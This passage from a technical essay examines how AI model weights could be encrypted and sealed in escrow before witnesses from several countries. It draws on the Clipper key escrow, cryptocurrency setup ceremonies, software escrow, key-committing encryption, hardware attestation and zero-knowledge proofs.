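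Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, set out the planned procedure a few days after the announcement. (Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University.) The chips would receive their keys inside a secure room, "essentially a vault", at the manufacturer Mykotronx, about 300 in a session. An agent from each escrow body would enter a secret random number of 80 bits into a laptop. From these two numbers and a chip's serial number the laptop would compute two values, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and combine them into the chip's key:

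$$U = U_1 \oplus U_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two bit strings and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. As with Shamir's key shares, someone who has only $U_1$ learns nothing about $U$. One agent would leave with the $U_1$ values on a floppy disk and the other with the $U_2$ values. Everyone would then erase what remained in the vault and might destroy the laptop too.

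This was a plan, and the government had not yet chosen the escrow bodies. Denning and Smid described the working system in *Key Escrowing Today* in September 1994. Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so they knew it well but were not neutral. They confirmed that officers from both bodies attended every programming session and supplied secret random values. The officers generated these at their own offices, carried them to the session on disks in numbered, tamper-detecting packages, and typed in more arbitrary characters there. If an officer needed to leave the room, everybody left and the officers double-locked the door.

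Afterwards four officers, two from each body, each carried home two copies of their body's half of the keys. They checked the number and condition of every package before and after the journey, and put the disks into safes that only two people together could open. The equipment never displayed a key. The working system also fixed a weakness in the plan, which would have let the two agents combine their numbers at any time and recompute every key from that session. The halves were now encrypted too, under a key that needed a number from each body, so neither body could read its own half alone.

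Of all the precedents, this one looks most like a sealing session, down to the travelling officers and numbered packages. It also has a weakness that matters for weights, because both officers entered their values into a single workstation, which computed the whole key. If its software had discarded their values and used keys that somebody had chosen in advance, the officers would have seen the same prompts and gone home with the same kind of disks. The programme guarded against this by wiping the workstation before its first use, installing shrink-wrapped commercial software and keeping the machine in a secured facility. These were sensible precautions, but the officers could not check the result themselves.

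The choice of key holders was also a problem. In 1993 Denning thought that one or both escrow bodies might be independent of the government, but the government chose its own standards institute, NIST, and a division of the Treasury. The two halves of the key were formally separate, but one administration could give orders to both holders. This arrangement gave sceptical citizens little reassurance about Clipper, and a weight escrow that divided its key among agencies of the depositor's government would give a foreign beneficiary about as little.

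Clipper's best-known technical failure was a flaw in the chip's design, which even a perfect record of every programming session would not have revealed. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding in 1994, as a researcher at AT&T, that users could encrypt with the chip in a way the government could not decrypt. Denning and Smid replied that the method was impractical for live telephone calls and that later devices would guard against it. As of September 1994, the escrow bodies had not released any operational keys, so that part of the procedure was still untried. AT&T was the only company to build a full product on the scheme, and the government later abandoned it.

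### One honest participant among many

Cryptocurrency developers have found a way to run a ceremony without anyone needing to trust the people or equipment in the room. Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, hides who paid whom and uses mathematical proofs to show that hidden payments are valid. The proofs need public values computed from a secret number. Anyone who learned that number could forge proofs and create counterfeit money, so nobody must ever know it.

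Six people in different places produced the list together in October 2016. One used a false name, and Edward Snowden confirmed in 2022 that it was him. Ethereum, a larger cryptocurrency network, ran a ceremony over the internet in 2023 to prepare for a cheaper way of handling data. It received more than 140,000 contributions, many from people who just opened a web page.

The arithmetic of the Ethereum version is simple enough to follow. Let $g$ be a public element of a mathematical group in which raising $g$ to a power is easy but working back from the result to the power is infeasible. The ceremony has to produce the list

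$$g^{\tau},\; g^{\tau^2},\; \dots,\; g^{\tau^d}$$

for some secret number $\tau$. The first participant picks a random number $r_1$, publishes the list for $\tau = r_1$ and deletes $r_1$. The next picks $r_2$ and raises the $j$-th entry to the power $r_2^{\,j}$, which gives

$$\left(g^{r_1^{\,j}}\right)^{r_2^{\,j}} = g^{(r_1 r_2)^j}.$$

The list now encodes the secret $r_1 r_2$, which neither of them knows. After $n$ participants the secret is $\tau = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$ modulo a large prime. If you multiply any nonzero number by a random nonzero one, the product is equally likely to be any nonzero number. So if everyone but one person conspires, they know the product of their own numbers, but as long as the remaining person chose at random and deleted her number, they know nothing more about $\tau$ than the published list reveals. Anyone can also check from the public record that each participant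 updated the list correctly. Zcash's 2016 protocol was more elaborate but gave the same guarantee, that one honest participant out of six was enough.

A ceremony that generates a random secret $\tau$ needs only one honest participant, because any random $\tau$ will do and she can undo whatever the dishonest participants did by mixing in a random number of her own. Escrowed weights can't have the same guarantee, because the beneficiary wants one particular file, the product of one training run, and only the depositor has it. A witness who mixed random numbers into the weights would ruin them. If the depositor brings the wrong file, the witnesses will help encrypt it, however many of them are honest.

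The method does carry over to the encryption key, which is a random number. Each party could supply a random string, and the key would be all the strings combined with $\oplus$. The parties would have to commit to their strings before seeing anyone else's, because otherwise the last contributor could choose a string that produces any key they want. However, the computer that encrypts the weights must hold the entire key while it works, like the workstation in the Clipper vault, whereas no machine in the Ethereum ceremony ever held $\tau$. An unpredictable key mainly benefits the depositor, who fears that someone will decrypt the file too early. The beneficiary is more worried about what is in the file, which joint randomness does not help verify.

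Like Clipper, Zcash had a design flaw. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the currency, discovered a mistake in the academic paper on which Zcash's proofs relied. The mistake had caused the 2016 ceremony to publish extra values that could have let anybody counterfeit coins, even if all six participants were honest. The company removed the flaw in an upgrade that October and disclosed it in February 2019, saying it had found no evidence of counterfeiting.

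### Watching a build, or doing it alone

Commercial software escrow is closer to the beneficiary's problem because it involves a particular file from a particular supplier. A company that depends on a vendor's program worries that the vendor will go bankrupt or stop supporting it, so the vendor deposits the source code with an escrow agent. Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build the program.

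A deposit of source code can fail in the same ways as a deposit of weights, so escrow agents sell several levels of testing. The cheapest is an inventory, in which the agent confirms that the files open and match the vendor's list. For more money, the agent's engineer watches the vendor's staff build the program from the deposited code and records the steps. In the most demanding test, the agent builds the program on a clean computer from the written instructions, without the vendor's help.

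A watched build shows that the vendor's staff can build the program on the vendor's machine. That machine has probably accumulated code libraries, licence files, passwords and settings that nobody thought to include in the deposit, and when a step fails, the engineer knows the fix from memory. The observer may not notice either kind of help. An escrow agent who rebuilds the program alone has neither, so anything missing from the deposit causes a failure while the vendor is still around to supply it. The agent also works as the customer would after a release, with the files and instructions but no one from the vendor to ask. Afterwards the agent can compare the result with the program the customer already uses, though two builds of the same code may differ slightly because some tools insert the date or a folder name.

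Escrow agents advertise high failure rates for deposits tested for the first time. These companies sell the tests and decide what counts as a failure, and the customers who pay for testing may not be typical. I trust the general claim that untested deposits often fail more than any specific percentage, because a deposit nobody has tried to use is likely to lack something.

For weights, the equivalent of a watched build is for the depositor to run the model in its own data centre while delegates watch it answer questions. The equivalent of a lone rebuild would be for the beneficiary to start the model on its own computers using only the deposit. This would reveal a missing configuration file or an undocumented piece of software within hours, but like any trial opening, it would also expose the weights.

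Businesses avoid this difficulty by trusting the agent. A vendor lets the agent read its source code because the agent has signed a confidentiality agreement, has a reputation to protect and can be sued. Countries that disagree about a frontier model may not find anyone they all trust to hold it unencrypted for a week, and no court could compensate them for the loss if the weights leaked. They could still have the beneficiary rebuild an older, harmless model that the depositor had packaged in the same way. That would test the packaging and the instructions, but not the contents of the real deposit.

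### Weights in a locked case

In May 2025 a representative of OpenAI reportedly arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with locked metal briefcases and an escort of armed security officers. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. This account comes from *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Exponential View, which explains that the weights could not be downloaded because they were going to Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network with no outside connection.

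Better-placed sources confirm the installation. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would put o1 or a related model on Venado for researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on 28 August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running o3. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) followed a reporter's visit to the laboratory in January. The briefcases and armed officers are quite plausible for a delivery of this kind, but are best treated as reports rather than established facts.

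The installation shows that a leading developer will let a copy of its best weights run on a trusted customer's machine, outside its own data centres. That customer was a laboratory of OpenAI's own government with decades of experience guarding secrets, so the installation is weak evidence that a developer would do the same for a foreign state.

If the newsletter is right, the guards and locks were there to prevent theft in transit. They protected OpenAI and the US government, and would have worked equally well if the briefcase had held the wrong model. Los Alamos didn't need the escort to confirm what it had received because it could load the weights and query the model, which a beneficiary holding encrypted drives could not do.

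## How a witnessed sealing of AI weights would run

Anyone who wanted to seal a model in front of witnesses would have to combine practices that serve other purposes: root-key ceremonies, cask loading, software escrow and the signing of published models. The combined procedure would take about twelve steps. It is inferred from those practices, and nobody has tested it.

In this example, the model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. Nine countries take part, including the depositor's own, and any six of them can open the file. These numbers are from the Forethought note.

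### Before the weights arrive

The parties first agree on a script that lists every command the operator will type, the digest of every program the machine will run, and who may stop the session. The script must also include a rule for what happens when a check fails. Delegates who have flown in for a ceremony that ministers are waiting to announce will be under pressure to accept a small discrepancy, and they will find it easier to refuse if they agreed on the rule a month earlier. Each delegation signs the script and keeps a copy.

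They should then rehearse on a model whose weights are already public. The delegates can take everything home, including the key, and check on their own computers that the ciphertext decrypts to the public weights. A successful rehearsal shows that the software follows the script, at least when everyone knows the result will be checked.

On the day of the sealing, the witnesses inspect the room and the machine. They look for network sockets and transmitters, photograph the circuit boards, count the storage drives, write down serial numbers, and put numbered seals on the case and the unused ports. The machine has to run the model as well as encrypt it, so it needs more than a terabyte of fast memory. That means a server with several AI chips, which has many more places to hide something than the laptop in the Clipper vault had. The witnesses can confirm that the equipment matches the list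 but not that every chip does what its label suggests, so it matters a great deal whose equipment they use. After the inspection, if one person leaves the room, everyone leaves and the witnesses seal the door.

### The weights and their manifest

After training ends, the depositor freezes the weights, so the file will not change again, and delivers them on a drive in a numbered bag. The witnesses check the number against the depositor's shipping record, then watch the operator plug in the drive. These steps show that the drive came from the depositor, but not what is on it.

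A model consists of several files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists the weights, configuration files, training logs and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Files that are signed separately can easily stop matching one another, so the paper recommends a single manifest that lists the digests of all the files and carries the developer's signature. For extremely large models, the manifest can give digests for portions of a file. Hashing the manifest produces a root digest, a single short number for the whole model.

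This is established practice for published models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its online catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A user who downloads one can run a free tool that recomputes the digests and checks the signature. NVIDIA also advises users to check the tool's own digest before relying on it, and witnesses at a sealing session should do the same.

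In the example, the machine computes a digest for each of the file's 932 pieces of one gibibyte (GiB), which is $2^{30}$ bytes or about 7% more than a gigabyte. At 32 bytes per digest, the list takes up 30 kB. The configuration files and tokenizer add a negligible few megabytes. Assuming the machine reads 2 GB a second, a reasonable speed for a fast solid-state drive, one pass through the terabyte takes 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes.

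CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. The depositor should therefore bring the manifest it signed when training ended, rather than a new one made for the sealing. If the digests match, the file on the drive is the one the depositor signed at the end of training.

The depositor could still have signed the wrong file. Under CoSAI's approach, a customer responds to a false claim by no longer trusting its signer. That is reasonable for a company that downloads models every month, but not for a beneficiary that discovers the false claim only when it opens the deposit.

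### What a digest tells someone with a stolen copy

Nobody can reconstruct the weights from their digest, but anyone with a copy can compute its digest and compare the two. A public digest would therefore help a thief prove to a buyer that his weights are genuine. Publishing the whole manifest would be worse, because a thief with only 600 of the 932 pieces could prove which ones he had. Configuration files are also short and contain guessable numbers, such as the number of layers, so an outsider could compute the digests of plausible configurations until one matched and learn the model's design without stealing anything.

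The digest adds only modest harm if the model is on public sale, since a buyer can already check a stolen copy by comparing its answers with those of the online service. If the developer has withheld the model from the public, the digest might be the buyer's only proof that the copy is genuine.

The depositor can avoid this by choosing a secret random string $s$ of 32 bytes and letting the machine display only

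$$d = \text{SHA-256}(s \,\|\, \text{manifest}),$$

where $\|$ means writing one string after the other. Without $s$, nobody can test a copy against $d$. The depositor is still bound by it, because it would have to find a different string and manifest with the same digest. The string $s$ goes into the deposit with the weights, so the beneficiaries learn it when they open the file. The witnesses write down $d$. The disadvantage is that the machine now has to compare the new manifest with the one the depositor signed earlier, since the witnesses can't see either.

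None of this applies to the digest of the ciphertext. A thief who has the weights but not the key can't compute it, so the parties can publish it as widely as they like.

### Test prompts from the same copy

Next, the operator starts the model from the copy the machine has just hashed, and the witnesses watch it answer prompts. If the depositor could use another copy for the demonstration, it could show its best model and encrypt a different one. The beneficiaries write some of the prompts themselves and keep them sealed until the session, so that the depositor can't train a weaker model to answer them.

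The script should set the model to always pick the most probable next word, which makes the answers repeatable. Rounding differences between chips can still occasionally change an answer, so the log also has to record the hardware and software versions.

Good performance on the test shows that a capable model was running in the machine, but proving that it is the depositor's real model is a separate and harder problem. The test is better at revealing missing parts. If the machine starts blank and loads only what the deposit contains, a forgotten tokenizer or software library will stop the model from starting while the depositor's engineers are still in the room. The witnesses have to make sure that the engineers add the missing part to the deposit, not just to the machine.

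The delegates seal the transcripts and take them home to compare with the model's answers after a release. They shouldn't publish the transcripts, because somebody with a stolen copy of the weights could run the same prompts.

### Making a key that nobody chose

Each delegation brings a string of 32 random bytes that it generated at home. All nine first post the digests of their strings on the wall. Then each enters its string out of the others' sight, and the machine checks it against the posted digest and combines the strings:

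$$k = r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus \dots \oplus r_9$$

The posted digests stop a delegation from changing its string during the session, and the witnesses keep the digests as their record. The delegations have to destroy the strings, because the nine strings together would otherwise provide a second, badly guarded way to recover the key. The original Clipper plan had the same weakness.

The machine splits $k$ into nine shares by Shamir's method and writes each one to a smart card. At this point, nobody has evidence that the cards hold the correct shares.

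### Encrypting a terabyte in 932 pieces

An obvious cipher for the job is AES-GCM, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in Galois/Counter Mode. It encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, as *Tessera* does, and attaches a tag of up to 16 bytes to every message. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US standard for this mode, limits a message to $2^{39}-256$ bits, just under 64 GiB, because the mode numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter. After $2^{32}$ blocks, the counter would repeat, and the stream would repeat with it.

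A terabyte is too long for one message. It needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{10^{12}}{2^{36}-32} \right\rceil = 15$$

messages, the denominator being the same limit in bytes. The parties would do better to use smaller ones. With pieces of 1 GiB there are $\lceil 10^{12}/2^{30} \rceil = 932$, and their tags come to 14,912 bytes, or about 15 kB. If a drive develops a fault, its owner then has to replace only one gibibyte from another copy. The machine can also hold a whole piece in memory until it has checked the tag, so it never passes on data that might be corrupt.

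The limit from 2007 still applied in the summer of 2026. NIST, the US standards institute, had not yet drafted a revision and was taking comments on its plans until 31 July (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). It intends to drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which wouldn't affect a deposit with 128-bit tags. It also proposes a wider variant with 32-byte blocks and a 64-bit counter. If that becomes a standard, a machine could encrypt the terabyte as a single message, though splitting it into small pieces would still make repairs easier.

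Every message also needs an initialization vector, a value that must never occur twice with the same key. The piece's number can serve as this value. Dworkin warns that repeating an initialization vector may compromise security almost entirely. If a check fails and the depositor corrects the file, encrypting the corrected version with the same key and piece numbers would reuse the same stream. Anyone who has both ciphertexts could then combine them with $\oplus$, which cancels the stream and reveals how the two versions differ. The delegations therefore have to make a new key after any correction.

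AES-GCM also lets each piece carry an unencrypted label that the machine includes when it calculates the tag. Here the label would give the piece's number and the total number of pieces, 932, so dropping or reordering pieces would cause an error on opening.

Meanwhile, the witnesses see a progress bar for eight minutes, which gives them very little evidence. The useful evidence comes afterwards, when the machine writes a copy of the ciphertext to each of nine drives and displays the digest. The witnesses copy the digest down by hand, and the delegations publish it the same day. Each delegation can recompute it at home from its own drive, without trusting the machine in the room.

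### Which key opens the file

An AES-GCM ciphertext can be made to open under more than one key. The tag protects against outsiders who don't know the key, but somebody who controls two keys can construct a ciphertext that passes the check under both, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains in *Improved client-side encryption*. Two people might then decrypt the same message and read different instructions. Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2022), in *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, built a tool that produces ciphertexts that each open to two valid files, in formats that include PDF documents, Windows programs and medical images.

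The trick works because the tag is a simple formula. For blocks $X_1, \dots, X_m$, which cover the label, the ciphertext and their lengths, it is

$$T = E_k(J) \oplus X_1H^m \oplus X_2H^{m-1} \oplus \dots \oplus X_mH.$$

Here $E_k$ is AES encryption with the key $k$, $J$ comes from the initialization vector, $H$ is the encryption of a block of zeros, and the multiplication is a special one for 16-byte blocks. Someone who knows two keys can compute $H$ and $E_k(J)$ for each. If he can freely choose just one of the 67 million blocks in a 1 GiB piece, he can make the two tags equal by solving one equation with one unknown.

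Each key generates a different stream, so a ciphertext that decrypts to the real weights under one key will normally decrypt to noise under another. An attacker who wants two readable files from one ciphertext needs a file format that lets programs skip the parts they can't use. A dishonest depositor wouldn't need a second readable file, because noise would be enough. Its machine could perform every demonstration with one key and write the shares of a different key to the cards. When six countries combined their shares years later, all the tags would pass, but the decrypted file would be a terabyte of noise.

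Witnesses can't rule this out by watching, but the order of the steps helps prevent it. The machine hashes the weights before the key exists, and the script fixes the initialization vectors and labels in advance, so an attacker can't choose any of the blocks. Any given second key would then pass the tag check on one piece with a probability of only $2^{-128}$, and would have to pass at the same odds on each of the other 931. This protection disappears if somebody leaves a few spare bytes in the label or hashes the weights after making the key, and a witness is unlikely to notice either mistake.

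It is safer to use encryption that commits to its key. Bozhko, in *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms*, defines key commitment as a guarantee that it is hard to find different keys under which any inputs encrypt to the same ciphertext. In the version that Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues (2025), in *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes*, adopt, an attacker must be unable to find two keys $k \neq k'$, an initialization vector $N$, labels $A, A'$ and files $P, P'$ such that

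$$\text{Encrypt}(k, N, A, P) = \text{Encrypt}(k', N, A', P').$$

There are several ways to add this property to AES-GCM. One from Gueron, in *Key Committing AEADs*, feeds the main key and a public random value $u$ into a function $F$ that produces two unrelated outputs:

$$k_{\text{enc}} = F(k, u, \text{"encrypt"}), \qquad c = F(k, u, \text{"commit"})$$

The machine encrypts with $k_{\text{enc}}$ and publishes $c$, the commitment. As long as $F$ is a good function, $c$ doesn't help anyone find the encryption key, and nobody can find another main key that gives the same $c$. Kampanakis and colleagues build their function out of AES. It adds three AES operations to each message, compared with the 67 million that a 1 GiB piece already needs. Engineers at the session wouldn't have to invent anything, since AWS's *S3 Encryption Client Migration (V3 to V4)* describes a released product that uses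 AES-GCM with key commitment. They would have to ask for it, though, because key commitment is not among the questions NIST put to reviewers in June.

The witnesses write the commitment $c$ next to the digest of the ciphertext. The digest fixes the ciphertext, including its labels and initialization vectors, and the commitment fixes the key, so the beneficiaries can get only one result when they decrypt the ciphertext with that key. The depositor can no longer change that result, although the witnesses can't tell what it is from the two numbers.

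The commitment remains useful after the session. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (December 2025) disclosed a flaw in six versions of its software for encrypting stored files. When the software kept the encrypted key in a separate file from the data, an attacker could replace that key with a new one. AWS fixed this by binding the key to the ciphertext. An escrow deliberately keeps its key apart from its data, and the custodians will have to move the shares into new devices every few years. Each time, they can check the new shares against $c$ before destroying the old ones.

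### The trial decryption

A trial opening during the sealing session avoids the drawbacks of a later one. The weights are already on the machine, and decrypting the ciphertext doesn't alter it, so the delegates can take home the same file they tested.

The operator unplugs the drive that holds the original weights, and the witnesses lock it in a box where everyone can see it. Otherwise, the machine could reproduce $d$ by computing the digest of the original weights again, without decrypting anything. For the same reason, the operator erases the machine's working copy and its record of the key, and restarts the machine. A hidden drive would defeat this precaution, which is one reason for counting the drives at the start.

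The delegates now draw lots for one of the nine ciphertext drives and for six of the nine cards. The machine rebuilds $k$ from the cards, compares the commitment with $c$, decrypts the 932 pieces and checks their tags. It recovers $s$ from the deposit and computes $d$ again. If the result matches the number on the wall, the delegates know that these six cards open this drive and produce the file whose digest the machine computed in the morning. The operator can also start the model from the decrypted copy and repeat a few of the prompts.

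Three cards remain untested, and a country that holds a false share might spoil any group it joins. The machine can check these cards without decrypting the terabyte again. Suppose cards 1 to 6 gave the right key. The operator replaces card 1 with card 7, leaves the other five in place and recombines. In Shamir's method, six points determine the curve. If the new group gives the same key as before, the new curve shares six points with the old one (the five remaining cards and the key), so the curves are identical and card 7 is good. The operator does the same with cards 8 and 9. Four recombinations test all nine cards, and therefore all 84 possible groups of six. The last three take moments, because the machine only has to compare each result with $c$.

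Without the key commitment, the parties could still do all this by comparing the rebuilt keys inside the machine, but the custodians would have no number to check against when they replace the cards ten years later.

### Sending the shares home and clearing the room

Each country's card goes into a numbered, tamper-evident bag, and two officers carry it home with a drive holding the ciphertext. The delegates record every bag number before they leave. On arrival, they check the number and recompute the drive's digest. Giving every country a complete copy of the encrypted weights and dividing only the key is more robust than giving each country part of the encrypted weights, as in the Forethought sketch. With complete copies, the beneficiaries can lose eight of the nine drives and three of the nine cards and still open the deposit.

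Clearing the machine mostly protects the depositor, who doesn't want a copy of the weights or the key to stay behind. The operator cuts the power so that the memory loses its contents, then removes the storage drives and shreds them. Shredding lets witnesses count the destroyed drives against the morning's list, whereas they couldn't see whether software had overwritten a drive. The operator also shreds the drive in the locked box, or returns it to the depositor.

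The two sides' interests conflict here because destroying the machine also destroys any evidence of tampering. A sensible compromise would be to shred the storage and keep the rest under joint seal, so that the beneficiaries' engineers can examine the circuit boards later if they become suspicious.

Finally, everyone signs the log, which is the script with times, names, seal numbers, digests and any departures from the plan added. A witness who missed something should be able to sign with a written reservation, since a log in which all nine delegations report no problems would be less credible. CoSAI treats every signed statement about a model as a claim by a particular party, which customers may or may not trust. The manifest is the depositor's claim alone, but all nine delegations sign the log, including the depositor's, which would make it harder for the depositor to dispute the record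 later.

The computing takes less time than the paperwork. Copying the weights in, hashing them and encrypting them each take one eight-minute pass. Writing nine drives one after another takes 75 minutes, and reading them back to check them takes another 75. Decrypting and hashing the weights in the trial adds two eight-minute passes. The total is about three and a quarter hours, plus the time for the test prompts. With ordinary hard drives at a tenth of the speed, the same work would take 32 hours, and the delegates would have to guard the room overnight.

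### Which failures each step addresses

The session protects much better against a damaged or incomplete file, a wrong key, or later alteration than against a wrong model. Two of the steps address none of these failures and are included for the depositor's benefit.

| Step | Record the witnesses keep | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the script | Signed script with digests of the software | None directly, but it defines what counts as a failure |
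| Inspect and seal the room and machine | Photographs, serial numbers, drive count, seal numbers | Wrong model or wrong key, by making a switch harder |
| Bring in the frozen weights | Bag number and shipping record | Wrong model, weakly, since the depositor packed the drive |
| Digest the weights | The value $d$ | Damage, once the trial provides a second value to compare |
| Run test prompts | Sealed transcripts with settings and versions | Incomplete file, and a wrong model if it is noticeably weaker |
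| Make the key together | Nine digests of the random strings | None (it protects the depositor against early opening) |
| Encrypt and commit to the key | The commitment $c$ | Wrong key, now or after a change of devices |
| Publish the ciphertext digest | The digest, in every delegation's notes and in public | Later alteration |
| Decrypt on trial | The matching values of $d$ and $c$, and the cards used | Damaged or incomplete file, and wrong key |
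| Distribute shares and copies | Bag numbers and digests on arrival | Later alteration or loss, since other copies survive |
| Clear the machine | Count of shredded drives, seals on the rest | None (it protects the depositor against leaks) |
| Sign the log | The log, with any reservations | Later alteration, by preserving the numbers to check against |

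## The case for attested hardware and cryptographic proof instead of witnesses

The ciphertext's digest is the only number delegates take home from a sealing session that they can check for themselves. For the others they rely on the machine, which displayed the digest of the weights, $d$, and the key commitment, $c$, and reported after the trial decryption that both were unchanged. A program written to deceive them could have displayed the expected numbers at the expected moments and answered the test prompts with a model from a hidden drive.

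Witnesses can't watch encryption, because it happens inside chips. Sending more people doesn't help, because all nine delegations read the same screen. A government that takes office eight years later would have to trust its predecessor's delegates, but it could check a digital signature or a mathematical proof itself. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a language model has computed, makes this argument about models that customers use over the internet. On this view, only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check later without having the weights.

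### How attestation controls a key

Weights can't stay encrypted while an ordinary computer uses them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that a model's multiplications require direct access to the weights, which is a problem if the model's owner doesn't trust whoever runs the computer. Confidential computing tries to solve this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and administrator. The processor decrypts the weights only inside this environment.

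The owner then needs evidence that the environment is genuine and runs the right software. The machine starts collecting this evidence as it boots. Before each piece of software runs, the machine hashes it and adds the result to a running value:

$$m_i = \text{SHA-256}(m_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{SHA-256}(\text{software}_i))$$

The last value, $m$, is the measurement. Changing one byte of any piece, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the measurement. Software that loads later can't restore the expected value, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen digest.

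The chip then signs the measurement with a private key that its maker has certified. This is the attestation:

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, x)$$

Here $n$ is a nonce, a random number that the checker has just chosen so that nobody can reuse an old signature, and $x$ is a short value that the software inside the environment can choose.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* shows how a model provider can use this when a customer runs the model on its own servers. The provider encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software that will run them, and stores the key and its release conditions on a key server. The customer's staff configure the machine and start the software. A verifier sends a nonce, collects signed evidence from the main processor and the AI chip, and compares it with approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features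 and revoked certificates. If everything matches, the key server checks who is asking and sends the key over a secure channel into the protected environment. The software can read the weights and answer questions only after it receives the key.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such arrangements. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present to obtain the key. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it.

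The standard also addresses an attack in which someone forwards genuine evidence from another machine. The requesting software creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key server then encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. The attacker doesn't have that private key, so he can't decrypt the model's key when he receives it.

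Siddique ran a small demonstration that kept the manifest the same but changed the reported software. The key server released the key to the approved software and refused it to the modified version. The demonstration tested only the logic, because the evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 cases, but it doesn't confirm the hardware results because it uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on AI chips.

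The joint signature would suit an escrow, with the beneficiaries acting as custodian, but the renewal rule would not. Under the standard, the protected software must regularly renew its authorisation, and if the authorisation lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique says the manifest "protects the model from the customer", and an escrow beneficiary is in the customer's position. If the depositor controlled the renewals, it could cut off the beneficiaries as abruptly as the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The beneficiaries should control renewal themselves or leave it out.

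### Attesting the encryption itself

In NVIDIA's flow, the provider encrypts the weights in the first step, before any chip has signed anything. The Weight Custody Manifest likewise governs the release of a key for weights that are already encrypted. Both control where someone may decrypt a file, but neither shows what the provider put in it. If the provider had encrypted noise, the approved machine would still pass every check, receive the right key and load the noise. An escrow beneficiary might not find out for ten years, whereas a paying customer would notice within a minute.

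The same hardware could produce evidence about the encryption. The sealing program would run inside a trusted execution environment and, when it finished, set

$$x = \text{SHA-256}(d \,\|\, D \,\|\, c),$$

where $D$ is the digest of the ciphertext. The chip's signature would then tie the weights, the ciphertext and the key commitment to a program with a known measurement. If the same program had also run the test prompts, it could add a digest of the answers. The delegates could check the signature at home with their own software, so they would no longer depend on what the screen displayed. This is an inference from how attestation works, and neither NVIDIA's flow nor the manifest includes such a step.

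The delegates would still have to know what the measured program does. Siddique warns that an approved measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe, and that attesting an application does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights. The beneficiaries' engineers would therefore need to read the source code, compile it themselves and check that they get the same measurement. This is manageable for a program that hashes a file, encrypts it and splits a key. The software that runs a large model on several AI chips is far bigger, and the chip maker may not publish all of it.

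### A proof that comes with the ciphertext

In verifiable encryption, whoever encrypts the data also publishes a proof that the ciphertext will decrypt to data with a stated property. Anyone can check the proof without the key, and the method doesn't rely on a trusted chip.

For a single number the method takes one line. Let $g$ be a public group element like the one in the Ethereum ceremony. The depositor has a large secret number $a$, and everybody already knows its fingerprint $A = g^a$, from which nobody can feasibly recover $a$. She picks a random key $b$ and publishes $B = g^b$ together with the ciphertext $y = a + b$, in arithmetic modulo the size of the group. Anyone can then check that

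$$g^y = A \cdot B.$$

If the equation holds, anyone who later learns $b$ can subtract it from $y$ to get $a$. Until then, the published values reveal nothing new about $a$, because someone who knows only $A$ could have picked a random $y$ and computed a matching $B = g^y / A$.

This trick doesn't work for a whole model. It would need a fresh key for every weight, and a weight stored in one byte has only 256 possible values, so anyone could guess it from its fingerprint. The beneficiary also wants proof of more than a match between the ciphertext and some fingerprint. That calls for a general zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

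An escrow would need the depositor to prove that there are weights $W$, a key $k$ and a random string $s$ that satisfy four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
w &= \text{Commit}(W, s) \\
C &= \text{Encrypt}(k, W) \\
c &= F(k, u, \text{"commit"}) \\
v &= \text{Score}(W, S)
\end{aligned}$$

The beneficiaries would know everything except $W$, $k$ and $s$. The equation for $w$ is a public commitment to the weights, which works like the digest $d$ but in a form that suits proofs. The equation for $C$ shows that the ciphertext contains those weights, and the equation for $c$ shows that the key behind the published commitment decrypts it. The last equation shows that the weights score $v$ on a set of questions $S$. The proof would also have to cover the configuration files and the tokenizer.

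### Proving a score without showing the weights

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for the scoring part. An auditor first chooses how to score the model and which scores to accept. The developer then publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights obtain the claimed score.

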